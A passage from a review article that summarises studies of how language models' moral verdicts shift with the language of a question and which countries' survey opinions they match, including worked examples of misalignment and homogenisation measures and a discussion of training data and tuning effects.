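Verdicts varied with language much more than the explanations did. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label the explanations that Qwen3.5-27B wrote, marking which of 15 reasoning steps each explanation contained and how far it drew on each of ten ethical theories. In all six languages, the explanations usually identified the problem and applied an ethical principle, but rarely suggested consulting anyone. Utilitarian considerations dominated in five languages, while the Hindi explanations leaned more towards duty. Because all the explanations came from one model, the finding may not hold for the other twelve models.

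The first version of the study, from September 2025, tested seven models in English, Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu. All its human judgements came from English speakers, so a Hindi answer counted as correct if it matched theirs. Farid and colleagues reported then that the models' reasoning itself differed by language, with more weight on duty in Hindi and Urdu and more on outcomes in English and Spanish, and they linked this to cultural differences. The revision still reports a trace of that pattern in Hindi but emphasises convergence. Conclusions about how models reason in different languages evidently depend a good deal on which models and languages researchers choose.

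Farid and colleagues checked whether shared training text could explain similar reasoning across models. They used OLMo 2, a mostly English 32-billion-parameter model whose training text is public, and searched that text for phrases from the model's answers. For English answers, about 97% of the matching web pages were in English, and for Chinese answers about 89% were in Chinese. The model's explanations therefore resembled different text in English and Chinese, which makes a single shared source unlikely.

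Only about 3% of the words in the English answers matched training text exactly, and almost none of the matches fell in the verdict itself. Correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training text equally. Farid and colleagues take this as a sign that the model generalises rather than copying remembered verdicts. However, their search limited how densely matches could occur, which may have kept the 3% figure low. A match also doesn't show that the matching page influenced the answer. The pages that most often matched the Chinese answers included essay-writing services, a video-game industry site and an article about the design of a restaurant.

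### Trolley problems in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) gives up realistic cases to cover a very wide range of languages. It builds on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should spare. The experiment collected about 40 million choices, and 130 countries had at least 100 participants each.

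Jin and colleagues wrote 460 such cases in English and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. Their test set, MultiTP, varies species (humans or pets), number of lives, age, sex, physical fitness and social status. They tested 19 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on the cases with the options in both orders. Many models refuse to choose between lives, so the researchers started each answer for them with words to the effect that the car should save one of the two.

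For each of the six dimensions, they worked out how often the model spared a given side, such as humans over pets, and how often people did. The misalignment score is the distance between the two sets of six numbers:

misalignment = √(sum of the six squared differences)

It runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Here is a worked case with invented figures for one language:

| The car spares | People | Model | Squared difference |
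|---|---|---|---|
| humans over pets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| more lives over fewer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| young over old | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| women over men | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| fit over less fit | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| high status over low | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The squared differences add up to 0.19, so the misalignment is √0.19, or about 0.44.

A model scores better when its answers are as divided as the population's. Suppose a second model always took the majority's side, with 1.00 in every row. Its misalignment would be about 0.76, much worse than the first model's, but it would agree with a randomly chosen person more often, in 70% of cases rather than 65% (assuming the person's and the model's answers are independent within each row). The first model is therefore better for representing the range of opinion in a country, and the second is better for giving the answer most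 people would give.

Llama 3.1 70B came closest to human judgements, with an overall score of 0.55 (lower is closer). GPT-4 scored 0.81, and GPT-4o mini came last with 1.45. Jin and colleagues attribute GPT-4o mini's poor result largely to its all-or-nothing answers. For instance, it spared humans over animals every time, which many people would not consider a fault.

The models' preferences shifted with language. Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to animals' lives in a group of languages that includes Georgian, Filipino and Maltese than in the rest. But the models matched people no worse in languages with fewer speakers. Across the 19 models, the correlation between misalignment and a language's number of speakers ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, which is close to zero. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment score was 0.58 in English, 0.58 in Icelandic and 0.37 in Luxembourgish, where a lower score means a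 closer match with people.

Jin and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that models serve speakers of minor languages worse. It seems to conflict with the low scores for Arabic and Hindi in *One Model, Many Morals*, but the two studies measure different things. The number of speakers is a poor proxy for the amount of training text, since Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but comparatively little text online, while Icelandic has few speakers who write a great deal. Choosing between a boy and an old man also takes much less language skill than judging a dilemma about a friend's excuse. The human choices are grouped by country and the models' answers by language, so the researchers had to match the two roughly, pairing the same English with the United States, Nigeria and Australia.

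The translations may also be inaccurate. Jin and colleagues paid online workers to rate them on a five-point scale and received ratings for 44 of the 107 languages. Eleven of those 44 languages had only one rater each. Most ratings were high, but Amharic averaged 2.0, meaning that little of the original sense survived, and Polish averaged 2.3. Each of these two averages comes from a single rater, who may have been wrong.

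### Tests on newer models

*Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) was an early comparison of how models reason in different languages. It gave models the Defining Issues Test, a psychological test in which people resolve dilemmas and rank the considerations that mattered, in six languages. GPT-4's results varied little between languages, while those of ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat 70B varied widely. This suggested that better models would vary less between languages, but later work only partly supports that.

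*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested models on 847 quarrels from Reddit and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas adapted from CMoralEval. In one quarrel, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when given the story in English and sided with them when given it in Chinese.

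Switching a question from English to Chinese normally changes both the language of the story and the language in which the model reasons. Li and colleagues separated the two by also asking models to reason in Chinese about English stories and in English about Chinese stories. Nine models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, completed all four combinations. Changing the language of the reasoning shifted the models' rate of blame by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the story. These averages understate how many individual verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

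The finding makes bad translation a less likely explanation, since the larger effect appears when the story stays exactly the same. But the instruction told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker", so it may have been playing a role. Li and colleagues tested separately whether such personas explain the effect, and they still attribute it to the language of the reasoning. Several psychologists have found a similar effect in bilingual people, who judge dilemmas differently in a foreign language and often give more weight to outcomes.

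The differences can also be small. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six frontier models, in nine languages, to rate how acceptable various acts were from 1 to 5. Even in the most divisive case, the average ratings in the nine languages had a standard deviation of only about a third of a point. A difference of that size could still change a borderline verdict, but it is far too small to amount to a different morality in each language.

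*Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (Basu, Kolari and Yu, 2025) found that GPT-5 did best on average across several languages and that other models were less consistent. A language model graded the answers, so the result partly depends on how well the grader handles those languages.

### Mistake or adjustment?

The model whose verdict on the paternity test changed with the language may just be unreliable. The parents, the money and the pregnancy are the same in both versions, and the language of a question is weak evidence of whose norms apply. The person asking may be a Hindi speaker in Leicester or an English speaker in Lagos. If culture matters to the answer, a careful adviser would find out where the family lives.

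But there is a reasonable case for letting the verdict change. People who write in Danish mostly deal with Danish officials, and Powdthavee's study starts from the idea that this can matter morally. Bribing an official for a permit is plainly wrong where the permit office works properly, but many people would judge it less harshly where nobody gets a permit without paying. A model that had learned this difference from texts in each language might be right to answer differently in Danish and Bengali.

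Powdthavee found only weak signs of such a pattern. When the questions named the bribery or tax evasion outright, the models' ratings varied across languages no more than they did on private matters such as deceiving a friend. When the questions only hinted at the institutional problem, the ratings varied significantly more than on private matters. However, his main planned comparison, between hints and plain statements, was not statistically significant. Nor was the link between differences in the models' ratings and differences in how well the countries' institutions work, except in an exploratory analysis that left out Chinese. The models were also most permissive in Hindi, although Bengali has the lowest-rated institutions in the sample.

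Three kinds of data would help to separate mistakes from adjustments. The most important is human judgements of the same cases from each community. If 70% of British people condemned the parents and only 30% of Chinese people did, the changed verdict would follow public opinion in both places. If 70% condemned them in both countries, it would be an error. (National values surveys can't settle this, because they record general attitudes and not verdicts on a case.)

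Researchers could also state where the family lives and vary the location separately from the language. A model that adjusts properly should give the same verdict on a family in Chengdu whether the question is in English or Chinese. If the verdict still changes with the language, the speaker's culture doesn't justify the change.

Measuring the effect of language also requires knowing how often the verdict changes when someone rewords the question in the same language. When Jin and colleagues reworded their trolley problems, two Llama 3 models gave different answers to any two versions about 19% of the time. In Farid and colleagues' study, models gave different verdicts in English and Spanish 18% of the time on cases of English origin. The models and cases differ, so the comparison is loose, but some of what looks like an effect of language may be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

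The evidence so far points more towards error than proper adjustment. On UniMoral, Farid and colleagues found only scattered links between models' choices and the moral values that speakers of each language reported, although 194 dilemmas per language is a small sample for detecting such links. In Li and colleagues' study, the models were also lenient on the Chinese dilemmas, and most became even more lenient when asked in Chinese. Proper adjustment should have brought them closer to the Chinese judges. It is unknown whether it would bring them closer to Chinese ethicists, because none of these studies asked a panel of ethicists in each country to judge the same cases.

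## Which populations' moral views do models reproduce?

To find out whose views a model's answers resemble, most researchers use the World Values Survey, which repeatedly interviews representative samples of adults in many countries, asking them the same questions about morality, family, religion and politics. The researchers put these questions to a model and calculate which countries' answers are closest to the model's.

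### From a survey question to a distance

The survey's ethics section lists actions such as cheating on taxes, accepting a bribe and getting divorced. People rate how justifiable each one is on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

Suppose the average answer to the question about divorce is 8.0 in country A and 4.0 in country B. A researcher asks a model the question ten times in A's language and gets five 7s and five 8s, for an average of 7.5, which is 0.5 points from A's average. In B's language the model averages 6.5, which is 2.5 points from B's average, so on this question the model is much closer to A. The researcher repeats this for the other questions and averages the distances, or calculates the correlation between the model's answers and each country's averages.

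An average can hide disagreement, so some researchers compare the full spread of answers instead. The Jensen-Shannon distance, for example, compares how often people and the model give each answer. It is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if people and the model have no answers in common.

What the answers show also depends on the wording of the prompt. If the prompt mentions no country, the answers show the model's default position. If it asks what people in Pakistan think, it tests the model's knowledge of Pakistani opinion, which the model could have even if its default position is different.

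In either case, the human answers come from the general public. A representative sample of Egyptian adults contains very few judges. The survey also asks about divorce in general, whereas a judge decides whether one particular couple may divorce and who keeps the children. A model could match Egyptian public opinion exactly and still decide family cases differently from Egyptian judges. Ethicists' views on euthanasia may also differ greatly from those of their compatriots. The studies below therefore can't show whether a model agrees with experts in any country.

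### The first comparisons

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) objected that researchers kept comparing models with "humans" as if people everywhere thought alike. They put questions from the World Values Survey's 2017–2022 round to a version of OpenAI's GPT available in 2023, sampling 1,000 answers to each, and compared the results with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Across 262 variables, many of them not about morality, GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were farthest from those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

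Atari and colleagues also correlated GPT's answers with each nation's averages. The correlation was weaker for nations that were culturally more distant from the United States (r = −0.70, across the 49 nations with data). It was stronger for nations with a higher score on the United Nations' Human Development Index (r = 0.85) and for those with more internet users (r = 0.69). Psychologists call the populations that GPT resembled WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). But on two of the main statistical dimensions in the data, GPT was an outlier from all the human populations, including Americans.

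In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare models' answers with people's, and later researchers have reused their questions.

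*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o (2024), with national survey data. All five models' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

### Naming the country

Tao and colleagues also tried naming the country in the prompt. This brought the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to the survey for 71–81% of countries and territories. For the rest it didn't help, and for some of them it made the match worse.

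*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) extends this test beyond commercial models and finds that naming a culture in the prompt still has a consistent effect. In most settings, prompts found by automated search brought answers closer to the surveys than hand-written prompts did. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cautions that earlier tests of prompts that name a culture covered too few populations and models to be very reliable.

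In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) tested 20 models from 2020 to 2025, all in English. For each country and topic, they told the model to recall the country's norms, reason about whether the behaviour was acceptable "in that culture", and give a score from −1 to 1. They averaged five scores and compared the averages with the World Values Survey (55 countries, 19 topics) and a 2013 Pew survey (39 countries, 8 topics).

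On the World Values Survey, Claude 3 Opus's answers had a correlation of 0.90 with people's answers, and GPT-4o's and Gemini Pro's both had 0.89. o1-mini, a model built for reasoning, had the lowest correlation, at 0.67. Averaged across the models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western regions, with the weakest results in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East.

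The correlation of 0.90 does not show that Claude 3 Opus can tell countries apart, because Mohammadi and colleagues calculated it across all 1,045 combinations of country and topic, and some topics get a similar answer nearly everywhere. For example, all 20 models gave strongly disapproving answers on terrorism and wife-beating. A model could get a substantial correlation without using the country's name if it had learned that people condemn terrorism far more than drinking alcohol. If its ranking of topics matched Western views, it would also do better on Western countries, as these models did.

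### Asking in the local language

Researchers can put the question in a country's language instead of naming the country. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo a 36-item questionnaire 100 times in each of eight languages. The questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to their contribution), loyalty, authority and purity.

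The scores varied with language, so the models weren't applying the same English morality in every language, but much of the variation doesn't seem to reflect culture. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo scored higher on all six values in the European languages (English, French, Spanish and Russian) than in Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese. They may simply have given higher numbers when the questionnaire was in a European language. All four models also gave more weight to loyalty in the European languages, whereas Atari and colleagues describe WEIRD populations as less loyal to their local groups than other people are.

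Aksoy then compared the models with 100 people in each of six languages. The two GPT models were generally closer to people than the two smaller models were. The match was most consistent in English, and the gaps were larger in Arabic and Japanese.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, covered many more languages and about 90 countries, but tested only GPT-4o-mini, the 2024 model that had missed the change from "shame" to "shave" in Schröder and colleagues' experiment. They used 13 ethical questions that have the same wording in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. For each country, they asked each question ten times in every language the interviewers had used, and weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews. In the Swiss score, for example, German answers count for about 70%, French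 for 25% and Italian for 5%.

GPT-4o-mini's answers differed considerably between languages, though languages from the same family did not reliably produce similar answers. Its answers matched people's moral judgements best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Vicario and colleagues list Durmus and colleagues' study among earlier ones that found only a weak match.

The model could infer the country only from the language. The design assigns the same Arabic answers to Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon and Morocco, so the model could not reproduce the differences between them.

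### How differences disappear

A model can follow each country's averages fairly well and still shrink the differences between countries. Researchers call this homogenisation. The invented example from earlier shows how it happens once it includes two more questions:

| Action | People in A | Model in A's language | People in B | Model in B's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 8.0 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
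| Accepting a bribe | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Death penalty | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The correlation between the model and people is almost 1 in A and 0.78 in B, so the model seems to match both countries. Vicario and colleagues measure how far apart two countries are with this formula:

distance = √(average of the squared differences)

The distance between the people of countries A and B is √((16 + 1 + 1) / 3), or about 2.4. The distance between the model's versions of them is √((1 + 0 + 1) / 3), or about 0.8, which is two-thirds smaller.

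Vicario and colleagues applied this measure to GPT-4o-mini and found that WEIRD countries and the rest of the world moved closer together. Distances between countries within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language.

Most of the shrinkage came from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. On these, the model gave answers typical of WEIRD countries in every language. One passage of the study describes the model as more restrictive than people outside those countries, but the study's formula and discussion imply that the model was more permissive.

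GPT-4o-mini condemned tax evasion, bribery, fare-dodging and benefit fraud almost everywhere, and more strongly than most populations do. People in nearly every country reject political violence, but the model's answers on it ranged widely and often fell in the middle of the scale. That result rests on a single question, and what counts as "political violence" may vary with the translation. Still, it shows that models can exaggerate differences between countries as well as shrink them.

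*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that, on six broad dimensions of culture, the models' answers for all countries sat close together near the middle of the scale, unlike the countries' real values. A model that gave the same middling answer for every country would seem to represent some countries well, but only because their real values are average. The study therefore adjusts its scores for this tendency.

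Differences within a country can shrink too. National averages already combine the views of urban and rural, young and old people. If a model gives nearly the same answer on every run, as GPT-4o-mini did on the beard scenario, it can't reproduce the range of opinion around the average. EvalMORAAL and the study by Vicario and colleagues both compare averages, so neither measures how much of that range the models lose.

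Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, offer some evidence from a task without a rating scale. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 language-country pairs, and translated every summary into all 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people wrote its moral, for a total of 588. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and five smaller models did the same, instructed to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. Wu and Piper then used embeddings to measure how similar the morals were in meaning.

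The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini resembled people's morals more closely than two people's morals in the same language resembled each other. A model can achieve this by staying near the centre of the human answers, and Wu and Piper suggest that the larger models do so.

Nearly all the models' morals also varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's morals mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. Two small models' morals varied more than people's, but Wu and Piper attribute this to poor answers. They had discarded about 12% of the human morals for looking AI-written, which might have exaggerated the contrast, but the results held when they put those morals back.

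There is weaker evidence that the lost variety was cultural. People's morals in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Those in the same language were only 0.011 more similar, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Most of the variety that the models lacked was therefore between individuals. Readers didn't seem to miss this variety. In a separate survey with more than 2,100 comparisons, they slightly favoured human morals from their own culture over those from elsewhere, but preferred GPT-4o's morals to both.

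### Are the answers stable enough to compare?

All the survey comparisons assume that a model's answers reflect something more stable than how the question was asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this assumption on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. The study changed only the format of 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, either by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

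A simulated hiring task showed similar instability. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models judged the pairs. The models' preferences changed when they had to give reasons before rating the letters. Some also changed when the prompt called the model a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. With one prompt from earlier research, the average distance between models and people was 6.1 times the average distance between people of different countries. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.9 times. Survey answers from Mexico or Japan would therefore be a better guide to Nigerian opinion than a model told to answer as a Nigerian. This is consistent with Tao and colleagues, because naming a country can bring a model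 closer to its people and still leave them far apart.

Khan and colleagues also grouped 65 countries by six dimensions of culture, then tried to recover the groups from only one or two. This worked little better than chance with the models' answers, but it worked no better with the human data, so it is weaker evidence against models in particular. The result is a good reason not to judge any culture, human or simulated, by a few questions.

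In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They got a similar result when they forced the model to choose, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. This shows how much the finding depended on the answers available. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o has no bias, since a biased person might also take the neutral option.

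Two studies from the same research group also point to instability. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) scored models by comparing the probabilities they gave to phrases such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable". Many older and smaller models had correlations near or below zero with the World Values Survey, and Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.04. EvalMORAAL reports 0.66 for the same model and survey, using nearly the same method. The two studies differ in some of the phrases and in how they treat missing answers, but it is surprising that such details could matter so much.

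Khan and colleagues, who raise this objection, accept that stable preferences may exist in particular circumstances, and they don't regard cultural evaluations as fundamentally invalid. EvalMORAAL provides only weak evidence of stability. It reports that the five scores for each item had an average variance of 0.12, which is a standard deviation of about 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, and repeating the same prompt doesn't test what happens when the format changes.

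Atari and colleagues gave GPT a broad set of survey questions, EvalMORAAL named the country in English prompts, and Vicario and colleagues asked in local languages. Despite these different methods, all three found that models' answers most closely matched those of people in Western or English-speaking countries. Random sensitivity to format would weaken that pattern but is unlikely to create it. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the models in these studies match the moral views of Western publics better than those of others, but not to trust the exact order of countries, such as Uruguay ranking ahead of Canada.

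## What does multilingual training data explain, and can the gaps be corrected?

Models' answers resemble Western opinion more than other opinion, for several possible reasons. English dominates the training text, and text in other languages may represent its speakers badly. A model may also handle all its languages through concepts it learned mostly from English. Developers then tune the model on the judgements of people from a few countries. The right correction depends on the cause, because more Hindi text might help offset the dominance of English but would not correct for tuning on American raters' judgements.

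### Too little text in most languages

Meta reported that just over 5% of Llama 3's training data was high-quality text in languages other than English, covering more than 30 languages. If this shortage were the main cause of the gaps, models that are more proficient in a language should also match its speakers' judgements better.

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models with better language skills match local opinion more closely in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, and compared the share in favour with real survey results. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the models with better language skills matched the surveys more closely in all four languages. Among three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, this held clearly only in English, and in Dutch the more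 skilled models matched less closely. Five of the six models gave answers closer to American opinion than to local opinion in Dutch, but none did in Portuguese.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their answers were noisy. How consistently a model answered the same question predicted how well it matched people better than its language skills did. Part of the apparent cultural gap may therefore come from inconsistent answers.

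More recent evidence also suggests that a large amount of text isn't enough. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared an American model (Gemma 3 12B), a Polish one (Bielik 11B v3) and a Chinese one (Qwen3-4B) with World Values Survey answers from the three countries. No model showed an advantage for its home country. Qwen3-4B, whose developers presumably used a great deal of Chinese text, matched Chinese answers worst of all. *CultureScope* (2025), which tests models on Spanish and Chinese culture, likewise concludes that they need knowledge of the culture, not just the language.

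### Multilingual and English-only models

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It compared two English-only model families, GPT-2 and OPT, with two multilingual ones, BLOOM and Qwen, and found no convincing advantage for the multilingual models. Changing the country in the question barely changed any model's responses. On the World Values Survey's moral topics, the average variance between countries was 0.075 for people and between 0.004 and 0.021 for the models. When asked whether people in two countries judged a topic similarly, every model was right about half the time, no better than chance.

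The models were very small by current standards, with between 125 million and 774 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and GPT-2 dates from 2019. If every model performs at chance, comparing them can't show whether multilingual training helps.

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested larger models in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments*. The full-size BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 46 languages, had a correlation of −0.05 with the survey. Gemma 2 9B, which Google had tuned mostly on English data, reached 0.44. But the study's result for Llama 3.3 70B differed sharply from EvalMORAAL's, so its ranking of models deserves little trust.

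By contrast, an older study suggests that multilingual training may help. *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (2023) tested models on proverbs and separated translation mistakes from a "culture gap" that remained even with human translations. Between Chinese and English, this gap was 5.7 points for the multilingual mT0 and 19.4 for Llama 2, which was trained mainly on English. But understanding a proverb is a different task from reproducing a country's moral opinions, and multilingual training might help with only one of them.

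Newer studies therefore consistently find that adding languages doesn't guarantee a better cultural match, but they don't show that it is useless. A fair test would need pairs of capable models that differ only in the languages of their training text.

### Text that doesn't speak for its speakers

A model could be trained on plenty of Hindi text and still learn little about how people in India judge family disputes. Some Hindi pages are translations of English ones, and a model trained on a translated American advice column learns American expectations along with Hindi words. Emigrants may write much of what is online in a small language, and their views can differ from those of people who stayed. Where elders settle disputes by word of mouth, their reasoning may never appear online.

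Some indirect evidence supports this. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, point out that a story set at Thanksgiving or in a Wendy's restaurant remains American when translated into Korean. Some of the web pages that Farid and colleagues matched to a model's Chinese answers, such as a video-game site, were also unlikely sources of Chinese ethics. Neither study measures how much such text contributes to the gaps.

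### Shared concepts

A model processes text in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes it to the next. Researchers can check which word the numbers most resemble between layers. According to *LinguaMap* (2026), Wendler and colleagues (2024) and Schut and colleagues (2025) showed that models such as Llama 2 pass through English-like intermediate states even when the question and the answer are in another language.

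*When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes the account that has grown out of this research. According to this account, the model converts the input into concepts that its languages share, works on those concepts, and then converts the result into the output language. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers copy the numbers that represent a concept from a run in one language into a run in another, and check whether the output changes to express that concept. A 2025 experiment of this kind showed that models use concepts that don't belong to a single language.

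Researchers disagree about whether the shared concepts are neutral between languages. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) describes one line of research that places their centre in the main training language. English need not be the only such language. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), researchers gave a model audio clips with English prompts. Of the words they read from its internal states, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese.

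In a more controlled experiment, *Double Trouble* (2026) trained 40 small models, including bilingual ones that learned English and one of eight other languages. It measured where the models placed English concepts such as "wedding dress" between pairs of opposites. In all 32 comparisons, the placements differed more between bilingual and English-only models than between two English-only models. Learning a second language can therefore change what a model associates with an English word.

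If the same happens with a concept such as duty to one's parents, a model might answer a Hindi question using a concept formed mostly from English text. That would explain why asking in the local language helps so little. This is a guess, because these experiments concern ordinary concepts, and a change in where a model represents a concept doesn't necessarily change its verdict.

### What tuning changes

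Tuning usually has two stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised tuning), then learns from comparisons between pairs of answers (preference tuning).

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) asked four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families 550 questions each on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, before, during and after tuning. GPT-4o labelled the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised tuning largely set the models' positions, often very early. Tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Tuning it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, raised that probability by only 1 point and the probability of a supportive answer by 15.

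Bhatia and colleagues think the neutral answers came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies in the WildChat conversations. If so, a new model can acquire an older model's tendencies, including any that came from the older model's raters.

Standard preference tuning changed the models' values less, because the better and worse answers in each pair usually expressed similar ones. But one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 27 percentage points.

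Bhatia and colleagues did not compare the models with any country's population. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) came closer to this question in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They tested models before and after tuning and found that tuning improved the models' abilities in several languages, but created disparities between English dialects and in how the models reflected opinions from around the world.

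In later comparisons, tuning moves different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) looks at conflicts between a culture's norms and a person's own preferences. Tuning moved Llama, and slightly moved Qwen, towards the person's preferences, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norms. The size of the change also varies. On the scale in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), tuning shifted the values of two Llama 2 models by 0.16 and 0.18, and those of Llama 3.1 8B by 6.03.

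An unequal mix of raters may also matter more than their numbers suggest. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tuned three models on survey questions to which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They varied the share of examples with each group's answer from 0% to 100%, then calculated

agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

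Suppose 70% of the tuning examples give the Democratic answer. If the tuned model gives the Democratic answer to 90 questions and the Republican answer to 10, its score is 0.9, and tuning has turned a 70% majority into a 90% one. Liu and colleagues found this kind of amplification with every tuning method they tried, on questions that the examples covered. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Countries may not behave like American parties, but if they do, a developer that recruits 30% of its raters outside the West may give them much less than 30% of the influence.

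### Reasoning in the user's language

Lee and colleagues tried to improve moral reasoning in several languages. Their benchmark, MCLASH, contains 1,852 situations in Chinese, English, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. A language model adapted the English originals to each culture, and native speakers corrected the results. For example, Amazon might become Naver or Kakao in the Korean version.

Each situation comes with descriptions of characters, and the model has to predict whether a character would find an act acceptable. In one case, an ethics commission reprimands an American fire chief who thought he could take wood from trees that his firefighters had cut down. The model has to predict whether a character who values ethical conduct in public service, but also believes in forgiving honest mistakes, would want the chief punished. The correct answer is "ambiguous", but the untrained model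 answered yes.

The MET method has two steps. The model first chooses from 37 moral considerations and ways of reasoning, which the researchers drew up with Peter Railton, a philosopher and co-author. It then reasons from its choices in the user's language. A version called MET-D adds training: the model works through invented cases, and the researchers train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. These are the average F1 scores on MCLASH, on a scale to 100:

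| Model | Without MET | MET prompts only | MET-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.8 | 58.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0 | 57.1 | 64.8 |

Prompts alone did little for two models and hurt the third, while training helped all three. Requiring the untrained Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language lowered its score by 2.17 points. The scores in the table's first column include this drop, so part of the gain from MET-D only makes up for it. The gain was about 2 points over the untrained model when that model could reason in any language. Reasoning in the user's language still has the benefit that users can read and check it.

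The models probably didn't learn much about culture. Training on Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean slightly lowered the Chinese score, although Lee and colleagues regard both cultures as Confucian. Training on either Korean or Hindi, which share a basic word order, raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that similarity between languages mattered, rather than similarity between cultures. The correct answers also come from the character descriptions, so a higher score doesn't show that a Korean ethicist would agree with the model.

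### Naming a culture, and the risk of stereotypes

Naming a country in the prompt is an easier remedy, and it still has some effect on recent models. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages. When the prompt was in English and named no country, the models' answers differed from people's by 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt reduced that difference, with negative numbers for prompts that increased it.

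| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Model plays a person from the country | Model predicts that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
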